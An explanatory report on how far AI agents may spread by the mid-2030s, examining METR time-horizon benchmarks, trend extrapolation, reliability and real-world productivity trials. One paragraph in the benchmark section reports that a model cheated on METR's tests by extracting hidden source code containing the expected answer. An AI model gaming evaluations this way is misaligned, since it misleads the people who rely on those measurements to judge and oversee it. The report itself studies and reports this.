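# How Far AI Agents Will Spread by the Mid-2030s, and How Far This Can Be Predicted

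## What is being forecast, and what would count as a larger change

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction, using tools and acting on the results. A person states the goal, usually in ordinary language, and the agent works out how to achieve it. Companies already use agents to write software, do research and deal with customers. Forecasters disagree about how far agents will spread by the mid-2030s. Some expect agents to change more in the next ten years than AI as a whole changed in the last ten. Others expect firms, courts and governments to slow the spread, and some doubt that anyone can know.

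Part of this disagreement is real, and part of it comes from people forecasting different things. Some are predicting when an agent will be able to do a job, while others are predicting when most offices will give it that job, which could be decades later.

### What an agent does

Software developers use small programs, called tests, to check whether the rest of their code works. Suppose a developer opens Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, and types a one-line instruction to fix the failing tests in one file. Anthropic's *Agent loop* follows this example turn by turn. The language model inside the agent issues a command to run the tests. The software around the model executes the command and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model reads the faulty file and the test file in the same way. The model then edits the faulty file and runs the tests again,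 and all three pass. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message that requests no further tool.

A chatbot that only answers could have explained what usually causes such failures, and might have suggested the right correction. But the developer would have had to run the tests, paste in the errors, make the edit and check whether it worked. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* attributes this difference to tools, without which the model can only reply with text. The tools and the code that connects them to the model are usually called "scaffolding". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says scaffolding also lets an agent make plans and remember details. Brand names don't reliably show which kind of system someone is using, because the same model can run in a plain chat window or inside an agent.

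The definition of an agent is a matter of choice, and the choice affects every count of agents. A standard textbook definition, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) takes as its starting point, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, including a thermostat. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) excludes ChatGPT on its own but includes a system that takes a research question and carries out the whole literature review. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents on the market, requires an agent to break a high-level goal into subgoals and plan over the long term, which in practice means it needs write access to a computer and a free choice of tools. Two accurate surveys could therefore report very different numbers of agents in the same month if they used different definitions.

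Agents can also keep the loop going for much longer than three tests require. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* reports that in September 2026 Carter Church, an engineer at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image, a blurry reproduction of an 1809 coded letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) gives the steps. The model transcribed about 1,300 hand-drawn marks and sorted them into 155 distinct signs. It then found a partial key that a historian had catalogued but nobody had connected with this letter, and the key fitted 33 letter values. The model worked out the rest with its own solver, though five signs remain ambiguous because each occurs only once.

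Beyond the six hours, Church spent some evenings going over the result and then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify it, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). So a person chose the problem and people checked the answer. The checking was fairly easy because a wrong key has almost no chance of producing coherent text that fits the history, but plenty of office work can't be checked this way.

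### Three stages of a forecast

From here on, capability means what an agent can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Adoption means actual use by people and organisations. Its breadth is how many people or firms use agents, and its depth is how much of their work the agents do.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, make a similar distinction, with three stages. The first, capability existence, is when a system with a given capability first exists anywhere, most likely inside the company that developed it. The second, operational deployment, is when that capability has become part of widely used products or ways of working. The third, the onset of societal transformation, is when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or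 relations between states on a significant scale.

A forecast can be right about agents' capability and wrong about their deployment, as an invented example shows. In 2026 a forecaster predicts that by 2031 an agent will be able to settle a home insurance claim, from first report to payment, as accurately as an experienced claims handler. The forecaster concludes that agents will by then settle most claims. In 2031 a careful trial confirms the first prediction, but regulators still require a person's signature on every refusal and insurers keep their records in software from the 1990s, so agents settle only one claim in ten. Claims departments have stayed the same size, as a sceptic predicted, but the sceptic's reason, that agents would never be good enough, was wrong.

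Forecasters from different professions can also seem to disagree when they are predicting different things. Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct. Even a small change to the question can shift the forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

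How long the gaps between stages last is a separate, contested question. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that AI will repeat this, since companies can distribute software almost instantly and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. But that figure measures breadth, and a person can open a free chat window in a minute without reorganizing a workplace.

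### The last ten years, and four ways to measure the next

The claim at issue is that AI agents will bring more change between late 2026 and late 2036 than AI brought between late 2016 and late 2026. Many people who expect large change don't make this comparison directly. For *Being Human in 2035* (2025), the research centre Imagining the Digital Future asked technology experts how people's capacities and behaviour would change over the next decade as they adapted to AI. Most expected "deep and meaningful" or even "dramatic" change. That is a different question from how far agents will spread, and a change can be dramatic without being larger than the previous one.

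The change over the previous decade was large. In late 2016 the most famous AI system was AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go that March. It could only play Go, which was typical of a time when engineers built one system to label photographs and another to translate. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind most of today's general-purpose models, and in late 2022 ChatGPT brought such a model to the public. Bengio and colleagues report that by February 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. Agents that could do much useful work arrived only towards the end of the decade, and then improved quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model that later read the Napoleon letter, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level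 mathematics. It also reports leading results in operating a computer, browsing the web and doing professional work.

Whether the next decade will exceed this depends on what one counts. There are at least four candidates:

1. The tasks agents can do. This is capability, and researchers often express it as a time horizon, the length of task that an agent can be expected to complete.
2. The people and firms using agents, which is the breadth of adoption.
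3. The share of work that people delegate to agents, which is the depth of adoption.
4. Economic output, meaning what the economy produces in total or per worker.

Whether the next decade brings a larger change than the last can depend on the measure, so a forecast has to specify one. This is partly because some measures have a ceiling. A test score of 98% can rise by only two points, so the change on that test is certain to be smaller in the next decade than in the last. The number of users is limited by the world's population of a little over eight billion, so 700 million weekly users of AI can grow roughly twelvefold at most, while the last decade's growth started from a tiny base. The next decade's growth will almost certainly be smaller as a multiple, but it could easily be larger in people added, since a few billion new users would far exceed 700 million.

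The share of firms that use agents can also be a misleading guide to how much work agents do. If 80% of firms use agents and each hands over 5% of its work, agents do 4% of all work, assuming the firms are of equal size. If only 30% of firms use agents but each hands over 40%, agents do 12% of all work, three times as much. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) points out that a firm may use AI tools without delegating anything economically meaningful to them. The share of work delegated is probably the measure closest to what people have in mind when they ask how far agents will spread, but the paper notes that comparable worldwide data on delegated tasks do not yet exist.

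Agents could take over a substantial share of work without noticeably changing economic growth. Suppose they do the 12% of work in the second case, measured by cost, for half the price. The economy saves 6% of its costs. If firms put all the savings to equally good use, output ends up roughly 6% higher, which is about 0.6% a year over ten years. That would be a considerable achievement for one technology, but hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations in growth. This estimate covers only existing work done more cheaply. Agents that made discoveries or invented new products could add far more, and much of the argument about very large change rests on that possibility.

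Codebreaking in 2026 shows that a change can be large on some of the four scales and small on others. The change in tasks was very large. People using AI had cracked most of the ciphers on Tomokiyo's list since mid-September, Tomokiyo said in an AFP report carried by The Straits Times in October. The change in users was very small because few people are amateur codebreakers. Delegation was nearly total in Church's case. The change in economic output was too small to measure. Historians had left many enciphered letters unread because, as Church put it, they "have more important problems to solve".

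### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

People who call the future of agents unpredictable may mean that the odds are known but the range of possible outcomes is wide. A die roll is unpredictable in this sense, since each face is known to have a one in six chance. Steady growth can produce the same situation on a larger scale. A quantity that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold in ten years, while one that doubles every two years grows 32-fold. If everyone agreed that the true pace lay between these two, and agreed on the odds of each pace, the forecast for 2036 would be extremely wide but still sound.

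Forecasting is harder still under deep uncertainty, when people cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities. This seems to describe AI progress fairly well. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow or level off for lack of data or energy, continue at recent rates, or accelerate dramatically because AI speeds up AI research. These scenarios rest on different accounts of what drives progress, so an average of them would not follow from any of those accounts. More information does not always bring agreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

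Some outcomes get no probability because nobody has thought to ask about them. In January 2026 a social network called Moltbook attracted wide attention because its users were more than a million AI agents. Security researchers then found exposed databases and activity that people were largely directing. It is very unlikely that any survey in 2016 asked about such a network, let alone about these problems with it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that scenarios, simulations and even science fiction can help people imagine possibilities that a trend line leaves out, though imagining a possibility does not show how likely it is.

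The three meanings call for different responses. When the odds are known, a forecaster should give a range wide enough to reflect them. Under deep uncertainty, the forecaster should give several forecasts and state the model behind each. For outcomes no one has imagined, a forecaster can do little more than leave some probability for "something else", and a planner can avoid commitments that are hard to reverse.

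### Point forecasts, ranges and calibration

A point forecast gives one number, for example that agents will do 20% of office work in 2035. A probability range gives two numbers and a degree of confidence, for example an 80% chance that the share will be between 5% and 50%. If the true share turns out to be 35%, the point forecast will be wrong by 15 percentage points, but the true share will be within the range. The range is also more useful beforehand, because it shows how unsure the forecaster is.

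One success proves little, however, because a range from 0% to 100% would also have contained the answer, and a range that is too narrow can contain it by luck. Stated probabilities should be judged over many forecasts, by how closely they match how often the events happen. This match is called calibration. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80% ranges for ten unrelated questions, about eight should contain the answer, and a forecaster with only four that do has been overconfident.

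Even ten questions make a weak test. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives each outcome an 80% chance would still get six or fewer right about 12% of the time, so a score of six does not prove overconfidence. Telling good forecasters from lucky ones takes dozens of settled questions, and questions about 2035 will not settle until then. Sarma and colleagues note that the field does not yet have enough settled forecasts to check calibration on AGI. Some forecasting platforms have strong records on well-specified short-term questions, but that does not guarantee accuracy about events without precedent.

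## Extrapolating from tests of what agents can do

One way to forecast what agents will be able to do in 2036 is to measure what they can do now and how fast that has grown, then extend the trend. Forecasters most often use the trend measured by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR expresses capability as a time horizon, which is the length of task at which it predicts an agent will succeed at a given rate. Task length is the time a human expert needs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a 50% time horizon of about four minutes. By autumn 2026, the best models had reached roughly a working week.

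Ten more years of such growth would give absurd numbers. The trend line is more useful for the next two or three years, and mainly for the kind of work METR tests.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The collection it used for the first half of 2026 has 228 tasks. Each comes with written instructions, such as to write a certain function, and a program that scores the result.

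METR then times people on the tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. About four people attempt a typical task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's value instead.

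Next, METR runs each agent six times on each of the same tasks and records every run as a success or a failure, regardless of how long the agent takes. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In the last step METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The curve is logistic, which means that it falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. Its formula is

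log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The number α is higher for a more capable agent, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the length at which log₂ t equals α/β. At p = 80% the odds of success are four to one and the left side is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by 1.39/β doublings.

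For example, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR results reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The two horizons are about two and a half doublings apart, which makes β about 0.57. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete an eight-hour task about a quarter of the time.

At the task length of its 50% horizon, an agent mostly completes some tasks reliably and fails others reliably. METR found that, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, all of a system's runs on a task ended the same way, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Rerunning an agent therefore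 helps much less than the 50% figure suggests, because agents tend to fail again on tasks they have failed before. If each run were an independent coin toss, six runs would produce at least one success 98% of the time.

### The estimates from March 2025 to November 2026

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), which put the horizon of the best models of the time, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at around 50 minutes. The paper also found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024.

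METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the set of tasks in January 2026, increasing their number from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 barely changed, at 196 days, but it was 131 days when METR counted only from 2023 and 89 days when it counted only from 2024.

Part of this speed came from the new tasks. On the old ones, the doubling time was 165 days measured from 2023 and 109 days measured from 2024. The revision lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 57% and 35%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. The models had not changed, but lowering the earlier horizons and raising the later one made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and calls the trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

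These different starting dates have caused confusion in the press. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) and Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) both attribute a doubling time of four months to METR's original chart. The original figure was seven months, and four months roughly matches the later estimate for models since 2023.

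Meanwhile, the tasks were becoming too easy for the agents. Version 1.1 gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. For its successor, Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed 24 hours for the end of the year. The interval is so wide because fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes, and an agent that solves nearly every task leaves little evidence of where its success rate would start to fall.

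Small decisions in the analysis also began to matter more. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) reports that correcting a mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

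Cheating also complicated the measurements. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic scaffolding. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected cheating and whether it counted correct answers reached that way as successes or failures.

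METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal, relying on the technology news site The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

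Those two figures fit METR's earlier measurements fairly well. Opus 4.5, from late November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours, and GPT-6 Astra was in use by September 2026. Going from 5.3 hours to a 40-hour week in about ten months takes 2.9 doublings, or one every three and a half months. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months also lies between METR's January rates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. The agreement is rough, though, because "about a week" is a round number and most of the human times in the new collection are estimates.

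### Extending the line to 2036

Suppose the horizon is 40 hours at the end of 2026, and a working year has 2,000 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles 3.3 times in a year and grows tenfold, to about 400 hours. If it doubles every seven months, it doubles 1.7 times in a year and grows by a factor of 3.3, to about 130 hours. The same calculation gives the longer spans.

| Years from the end of 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
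|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 hours (10 working weeks) | 130 hours (3 working weeks) |
| 2 | 2 working years | 430 hours (11 working weeks) |
| 5 | 2,100 working years | 7.6 working years |
| 10 | about 200 million working years | 2,900 working years |

The two forecasts differ by a factor of three after one year and by a factor of about 75,000 after ten. Both rates come from the same research programme, and they differ mainly in the period over which METR fitted the trend.

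Neither ten-year figure can be a literal prediction. Two hundred million working years is five million 40-year careers. METR requires a task to be a coherent unit of work that nobody could easily split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. It is hard to think of a single task that would take 200 million years, and nobody could time a person doing it. Even 2,900 years of work would occupy a thousand engineers for almost three years.

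But the two rates imply more similar outcomes for 2036 than the table suggests. Even at the slower rate, the horizon passes seven working years by the end of 2031, which is longer than almost any software task that one person takes on alone. If either rate held, agents in 2036 would be able to do practically any well-specified software job that people could set and check. The important questions are whether the growth will continue and whether it applies to other kinds of work.

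The choice of rate matters more for nearer dates. Going from a 40-hour horizon to one working year takes 5.6 doublings. Agents would reach it in early September 2028 at the faster rate and in spring 2030 at the slower one. Growth soon makes up for errors in today's level. If the true horizon were four hours instead of 40, every later date would slip by only one year at the faster rate and just under two at the slower.

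METR found that an exponential fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. It also rejects an S-shaped curve, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing and because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of its ceiling.

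That is a good reason not to fit an S-curve, but it also means the data can't rule one out. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable models to the results of version 1.1. All four matched the past about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. A ten-year forecast therefore has to rest on a view of what causes the growth and how long those causes will last.

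One such view concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on version 1.1, put growth at about ten times a year. It expected growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing and could no longer expand so quickly. A doubling every 3.6 months is also ten times a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, though the forecast period runs through 2027.

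### Errors in the human times and in the shape of the curve

METR's measurement is based on how long tasks take humans. These times are imprecise, but METR's curve treats each one as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with the uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The horizons moved much more. If the human times were all too long or all too short, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A horizon measured at 40 hours could then truly be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. At the recent pace, though, horizons grow by that factor in only about four months.

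METR averages only the successful human times, so a task that one person finishes in three hours and three others give up on counts as a three-hour task. This underestimates how long such tasks take people, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failures raises the agents' horizons by 28% to 47%. METR mentions an error in the other direction, which is that its testers lack the background professionals have in their own jobs, so the recorded times are probably too long for an expert who knows the project.

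ErnestScribbler could not test for one further bias, which might change the doubling time itself. METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If so, the long tasks would look shorter than they are compared with the short ones, and real growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, criticise the shape of the curve. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a person makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the relationship bend, and found that it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. For an AI, a 25-minute task in this collection is barely harder than a three-minute one. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier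 than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Their version predicted results better than METR's method did on tasks not used to fit it, on all twelve measures they tried. The improvement came largely from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of these the new estimate falls outside METR's confidence interval. So the criticism applies mostly to models far weaker than those of late 2026. Nguyen and Fithian also say they do not challenge the exponential trend. When they plotted a plain score of each AI's ability, without converting it into human time, the result was almost identical to METR's line.

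Their finding is more worrying for extrapolation. The old tasks take up to about 30 hours, and the relationship may not stay linear beyond that. If month-long tasks were hardly more difficult for an AI than week-long ones, the horizon would jump from a week to a month with little real progress. If they were far more difficult, the horizon could stall for a year while agents steadily improved.

METR had already accepted part of this. In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) says that a more flexible curve would be better, and that it kept the simple one partly because it is easy to understand.

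Some critics think that METR's chart understates progress. People also fail at long tasks, so a fixed 50% success rate may be the wrong standard. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead finds the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. This measure doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

The idea is sensible, but the number depends on where two sloping curves cross. The closer the two slopes are, the further a small improvement or error moves the crossing point. Suppose each doubling of task length lowers the human curve by 0.4 and the agent's by 0.5, on the logarithmic scale in METR's formula. An improvement that adds one doubling to the agent's 50% horizon would then move the crossing point by five doublings.

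### Reliability

An agent that succeeds half the time is useful when someone can easily check the result and throw away the failures. For much other work, even an 80% success rate is too low. If a job has five steps and an agent has an independent 80% chance of getting each one right, it will complete the whole job only 33% of the time. At 99% per step, it would complete the job 95% of the time.

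GPT-5's curve puts its horizon at more than two hours for 50% reliability but, if extended to 99%, only about half a minute. The half-minute estimate deserves little trust because it depends on the exact shape of the curve at an extreme where METR has few tasks. METR says this is why it doesn't publish a 99% horizon. A reliable estimate would require many more very short tasks, for which human times are hard to measure, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

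METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend anyway, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, according to METR's limitations note, the two horizons are not fully independent. Both come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers. An agent's 80% horizon could even fall if the agent got better at very long tasks and no worse at short ones. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are too long by about a factor of ten. If the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, an error of that size delays each milestone by about a year. If the 80% horizon grows more slowly, the delay gets longer with every milestone.

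METR's six runs show whether an agent can repeat a success on the same task, but not whether it could cope with a slightly different one, which is closer to what an office would need. Kelly and colleagues at Google examined this in *Humanity's First Exam*, published on 24 November 2026. They gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, which they had built from questions that at least one model had got wrong.

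### Tidy tasks, messy tasks and judgment

METR says its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. They are self-contained, the instructions are complete, and a program can check whether the result is right. In most jobs, people rely on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project, and nobody has written down exactly what counts as success. A two-hour task in METR's sense is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours, not someone who knows the project well. For these reasons, METR rejects the idea that an eight-hour horizon would let AI automate all jobs.

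METR has also measured some of the difference. In its original research, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole rather than only by an automatic test. For example, code can pass every test and still be too badly organised for a colleague to use.

Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to several other benchmarks. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

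If growth is equally fast in every kind of work, even a large gap means only a limited delay. A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings, which take two years at the faster rate and about four at the slower one. This is probably the best argument for expecting the trend in software to appear in much other work before 2036.

The argument holds only if the other trends are real. A critic replying to readers in Transformer, a publication about AI, doubts that METR's comparison shows this, because people guessed the human times for many of the other benchmarks, the tasks are just as artificial, and the leading AI companies train their models heavily on all of them. Several charts with the same flaws can show the same trend without confirming it. The method also fails in some fields, because a time horizon means little where longer tasks are not harder. Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's own test of video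 understanding, where the time a task took humans had little to do with whether an AI succeeded, and to a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

Extrapolation is also more doubtful for work that calls for judgment, because the way companies train models may favour other work. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, and it has driven much of the progress in programming and mathematics, where tasks are verifiable, meaning that a program can check success quickly. By contrast, it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

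METR has started to test such work. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release, one of the five tasks used a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated. According to Newsroom America's description of the November update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new AI tests that its researchers could use. Its staff scored the designs and found none useful.

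Models have made some progress on this last task. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it had rated models "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than actual usefulness, since the rating would otherwise be hard to reconcile with the staff's verdict. Moving up a grade in one year is encouraging, but grades have no doubling time, so forecasters can't extend them to 2036 as they extend the horizon. Faisal notes that METR has only a few judgment tasks, and Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on this kind of work will remain difficult to establish.

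The gap also appears outside philosophy and research design. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found on its own employees' work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

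## Trials and records of agents in real work

Researchers can study agents in ordinary work by running a trial that randomizes when people may use AI, or by examining records of what agents did for a company, as Naam does. Both methods give lower figures than the benchmarks do.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

The best-known trial is METR's, from the first half of 2025. It involved sixteen developers who had contributed to their open-source projects for about five years on average. They listed 246 real jobs from those projects, such as fixing bugs. For each job, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools, and the developer recorded how long it took. If the developers had chosen for themselves, they might have saved AI for the easy jobs, which would have made it look faster than it was.

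The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the jobs took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

The measured slowdown is now out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models with time horizons of an hour or less. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they could accept having been slower a few months earlier but found a slowdown "much much harder to believe now". They added that anyone citing the result three months later would be making a mistake.

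The developers' misjudgment is probably the more lasting finding. They got the direction of the effect wrong even though they had done the work themselves, so people's own reports of how much time AI saves them are weak evidence.

### Why the follow-up could not measure the speed-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on jobs (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, corrects posts that presented the 18% as a proven gain.

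METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some of the keenest users did not take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of the developers who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they feared having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

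A trial can miss some or all of the time AI saves if developers hold back the jobs it speeds up. In a hypothetical case, a developer has ten jobs that each take ten hours by hand. AI halves the time on four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 20 of the 100 hours, or 20%. If the developer submits all ten jobs, the trial will show a saving of about 20%. If the developer holds back two of the four jobs that AI speeds up, it will show 12.5%, and if the developer holds back all four, it will show no saving.

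Some developers started an agent on one job and worked on another while they waited, which made it unclear what counted as "time spent" on a job. One developer completed none of the jobs randomly assigned to be done without AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to correct for the missing jobs and developers. It deliberately used assumptions that favour a high speed-up, and estimated a speed-up of 20%. This is a guess about missing data, but it suggests that selection was not necessarily masking a very large effect in late 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says only that the newer models cause "material acceleration".

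METR expects the problem to get worse as agents improve. It is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and trials that assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Such trials need people willing to work without agents, and if agents become as useful as their makers hope, few of them will be left by 2030.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

*Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post by OpenAI, examines what the company's own researchers asked coding agents to do and how often the agents succeeded. This method needs no comparison group. An AI classifier judges each session, and OpenAI leaves out sessions with uncertain outcomes. It sorts the tasks by the estimated time a person would need.

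The company updated the method and published new results on 18 November in a second post, on the "jagged frontier", meaning how unevenly agents perform on different kinds of work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the rates at which agents finished without any human help, shown in the first two rows below. The other two rows are estimates made by drawing METR's curve through the two success rates for each month, treating the tasks as three and six hours long.

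| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's recent trend, but the horizon at 80% success barely changed. Success on long tasks rose enough to flatten the curve relating success to task length, so in October length predicted success less well, and many of the failures had some other cause.

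The kind of work is one possible explanation. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), from August to mid-October agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time when researchers asked them to watch training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when asked to write the code that runs finished models for users. The second task is programming, the work in which agents have had the most training and the best benchmark scores.

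OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do, so the rise in the success rate since March does not measure capability alone. Researchers who learn what agents are good at will pick more suitable tasks, which will raise the success rate even if the agents stay the same. But researchers who come to trust agents may give them vaguer and harder requests, which would hide real improvement.

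An agent that doesn't finish a task unaided may still be useful. In the six months before the September post, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Researchers therefore got finished tasks much more often than agents completed them unaided. In interviews for the November post, they still criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop".

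Google has released less information. From data in the model card released with Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, Naam derives an 80% horizon of about nine minutes on internal work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that some components of AI research are being automated but humans remain involved.

### Testing Naam's comparison

Naam finds that benchmark-based 80% horizons are 33 times as long as internal ones for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google when similar models are compared. The ratios rise to 133 and 177 when Naam compares the internal figures with the best model available on 1 September 2026, which has a benchmark-based 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. The OpenAI figure is reasonably close to the 17 minutes in the table above.

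So the choice of models alone changes the ratio fourfold. Some readers objected that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, in which case the larger ratios partly compare one company's model with work at another. Naam's critique uses hardly any Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released comparable records. The smaller ratios avoid this problem, so they are more credible.

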